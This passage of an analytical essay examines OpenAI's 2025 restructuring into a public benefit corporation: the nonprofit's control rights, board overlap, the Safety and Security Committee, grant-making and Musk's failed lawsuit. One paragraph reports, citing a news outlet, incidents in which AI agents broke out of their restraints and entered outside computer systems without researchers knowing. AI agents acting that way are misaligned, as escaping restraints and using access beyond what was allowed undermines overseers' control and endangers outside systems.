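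The Class N stock also requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, issues stock that carries votes on directors.

Other terms deal with safety. When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director.

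Zvi thinks these terms have "real teeth". He would have liked the nonprofit to hire and fire the chief executive itself, because going through a second board takes time in a fast-moving situation. He also notes that the nonprofit can give up its Class N stock, and asks what happens if Altman wants that. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, but the memorandum gives it no veto, so it would have to go to court to block one.

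Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the deal with both the old structure and OpenAI's 2024 plan. The group, whose organizers include former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had campaigned against the restructuring. The table summarizes part of its comparison.

| | 2019–2025 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
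| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None | Approves safety decisions, appoints and can remove directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all above-cap profits | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The deal is better than the 2024 plan on almost every point but worse than the old structure on most, so Zvi and Not For Private Gain largely agree about control. Zvi counts the promise to help a rival as a bonus, but the group is more cautious. The promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the group says it isn't legally binding.

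Zvi also overstates one of the nonprofit's powers. He writes that it alone can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the certificate that shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote. They can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacements. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. If dilution cut the nonprofit's stake to 18%, that figure would fall to about 81%.

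### Will the nonprofit use its powers?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit." The board's firing of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but what followed mostly supports Weissman. Altman was back within days, and according to 80,000 Hours, seven of the nine board members in late 2024 had joined within the previous year.

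A more specific problem is that the nonprofit and the company have nearly all the same directors. The nonprofit's directors can fire the company's, but they would mostly be firing themselves. California also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter Obsolete that four of the eight company directors plausibly don't qualify. They are Altman and three directors who run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. OpenAI's later list of directors no longer includes the economist Larry Summers, whom Lovely had counted as independent, so those four would now be a majority of seven.

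Still, people who sit on both boards have a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission when they act for the nonprofit, and the attorneys general can sue them for neglecting it. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Lovely that this makes the overlap less of a problem. Zvi doubts that Delaware would ever sue.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Zvi quotes, expects OpenAI to classify most business decisions, such as pricing, partnerships and release dates, as non-safety issues, so that directors can weigh profits as usual. The memorandum partly prevents this. The mission-only rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, so once the committee has stepped in, the company can't avoid the rule by calling a release date a commercial matter. But the committee has to step in first, and the 2024 document that sets out its powers isn't public. Some decisions with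 large consequences for safety, such as lobbying, may fall outside the rule altogether.

Not For Private Gain raises a problem that Zvi doesn't mention. The warrant pays out only after a steep rise in the share price, which gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, and the nonprofit's directors make up the committee that can halt a release.

### Does a public benefit corporation only have to maximize profit?

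OpenAI writes that its new public benefit corporation, unlike a conventional company, must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. Zvi calls this a mischaracterization. In his view, the law allows a public benefit corporation to consider broader interests but in practice doesn't require it to do anything except maximize profits.

OpenAI's account is closer to the text of the law. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board that openly ignored everything but profit would be breaking the law.

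Zvi is mostly right about enforcement. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. They must own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth once the company is listed on an exchange. Few investors would go to court to make their own company less profitable. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that a PBC's public goal is "aspirational" and nothing like the binding duties of a charity.

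But OpenAI Group PBC differs from a typical PBC because one of its largest shareholders is a charity with a duty to the mission, and its certificate forbids directors to consider profit on safety issues. Zvi's description fits the company's business outside those issues much better.

### What has happened since the deal?

The main public change is that the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining both the nonprofit's board and the company's, but the nonprofit's announcement says he will only be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

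The difference matters because OpenAI had promised both states that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano fulfills the promise to Delaware. California's memorandum is stricter and requires a "current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). On a natural reading, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI had also said that an existing director would switch to serving only on the nonprofit's board, but the announcement of Christiano's appointment doesn't mention any such switch.

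In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. He is not an obvious choice for a board that wants to avoid trouble, so his appointment is some evidence against Zvi's view that Altman has captured the board, though Christiano has only one vote. One critic, replying on LessWrong to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, saw the appointment as another case of AI companies capturing the safety community.

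He joined after a series of incidents in which, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), AI agents broke out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. The committee isn't publicly known to have halted any release, over these incidents or for any other reason. It may have done so privately. The memorandum doesn't require it to publish its decisions, so outsiders currently can't tell whether it is working.

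### Could any price have been enough?

On money, The Midas Project's view is the closest to Zvi's. It says the nonprofit gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars", a range that reflects the uncertainty better than Zvi's minimum of $250 billion. It also calls OpenAI possibly one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history, from the public's point of view. That judgment depends on where you start measuring, as Zvi partly concedes. OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations by 2019, according to Chan Loui, and the nonprofit ended up with stock worth a thousand times as much. But that return doesn't show that the nonprofit got a fair price, because a charity can make a huge return on an asset and still sell it for half its value.

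Chan Loui doubted that money was the right measure. She told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit matters because it sits inside a company building AGI and can guide the work. She said that adequate compensation for losing that position is "not a numerical amount".

The Not For Private Gain letter of April 2025 used this to argue for blocking the restructuring. More than 30 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. As Lovely reported in Obsolete, the letter argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, not to make money or win market share. On that reading, controlling a leading AGI developer serves the purpose in a way that grants to hospitals or schools can't, so no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control.

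Lovely raised a possible exception. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, its rivals might overtake it, so a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding limits on all AI companies. He didn't expect this to happen. But the exception shows that "no price" is a judgment about what money can achieve, and someone who thinks OpenAI has little influence over its rivals could reasonably disagree.

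Chan Loui and the letter were both responding to a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Once the final deal preserved some of that control, Not For Private Gain also addressed price. It said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, and that otherwise the deal was "a loss for the public". That is close to Zvi's position. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* went further, urging them to reject a $100 billion stake and arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

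The critics may have won the nonprofit a larger stake even though they didn't stop the deal. Not For Private Gain cites press reports from January 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit a stake of about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation used. The nonprofit ended up with 26%. At a $500 billion valuation, the increase is worth roughly $35 billion to $85 billion, and pressure from the attorneys general probably accounts for some of it.

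A bid from Elon Musk may account for some of it too. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in early 2025. The bid equaled 62% of OpenAI's valuation in the previous funding round and 32% of its valuation in the next one, both above 26%. It is the only known outside offer for what the nonprofit owned. However, it included control, and Obsolete suggests that Musk was probably trying to drive up the price or disrupt the restructuring.

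### Where is the nonprofit's money going?

The grants announced so far don't support Zvi's forecast that much of the nonprofit's $25 billion pledge would flow back to OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that nearly all of the roughly $41 million the foundation gave in 2025 went to more than 200 nonprofits as unrestricted grants. One recipient, the community organizing network PICO California, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for more oversight of OpenAI. The network's director said its $450,000 grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy.

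The nonprofit expanded its giving in 2026. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for nonprofits and universities to create and preserve scientific datasets. One recipient, OpenADMET, will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, which can use any company's AI tools or none, though some will no doubt pay for ChatGPT.

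These two announcements cover about $175 million, while the nonprofit has reportedly approved $1 billion in grants in 2026. The announcements are evidence against Zvi's forecast but don't refute it. His other prediction, that much of the money would go to worthwhile causes that have little to do with the dangers of AGI, is holding up better. The nonprofit has an AI resilience program, but Not For Private Gain warns that it could avoid research that exposes risks in OpenAI's own models.

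Zvi wanted the money spent soon, but the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, or $1.5 billion a year, and at that rate the pledge would last almost 17 years. Most large US foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. It also can't spend unlisted stock directly, and its giving is growing quickly from a very low base, with 2024 grants of $7.5 million according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

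### Did Musk's lawsuit settle whether the deal was fair?

When Zvi wrote the post, he considered Musk's lawsuit the last major obstacle to the deal. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, had sued to stop it from abandoning its nonprofit structure. By January 2026 he was seeking $134 billion in damages.

Musk's difficulty was standing, the requirement that someone who sues has a legally recognized stake in the dispute. The attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose, so Musk asked California for "relator status", which would have let him sue in the state's name. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused, noting that Musk appeared to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI, and he had to proceed in his own name.

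Zvi wrote that the judge had made clear the suit "otherwise has merit". In Obsolete, Lovely made the narrower claim that the judge had said she would have the power to block the restructuring if Musk had standing, which is not the same as saying he deserved to win.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. By then Musk was claiming $150 billion, and a jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In June, a judge dismissed an xAI lawsuit, unrelated to the restructuring, that accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

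The verdict is a serious setback for anyone hoping a court would undo the deal, but it doesn't establish that 26% was a fair stake for the nonprofit. A jury can find that OpenAI owes Musk nothing without deciding what the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap was worth, and an appeal might not decide that either.

The verdict also didn't resolve an objection that Lovely heard repeatedly from legal experts, that OpenAI should have had to prove that restructuring would serve its mission better than keeping the existing structure. Neither attorney general's announcement includes that comparison. Lovely suspects that politics played a part, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California. Altman says he told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. The first commitment in the California Department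 of Justice's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

The attorneys general can still act. California's memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's consent. Disputes over its terms would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Those terms cover control in detail but include little about price, so a future case over a broken safety promise would be much easier to bring than one over the size of the nonprofit's stake.
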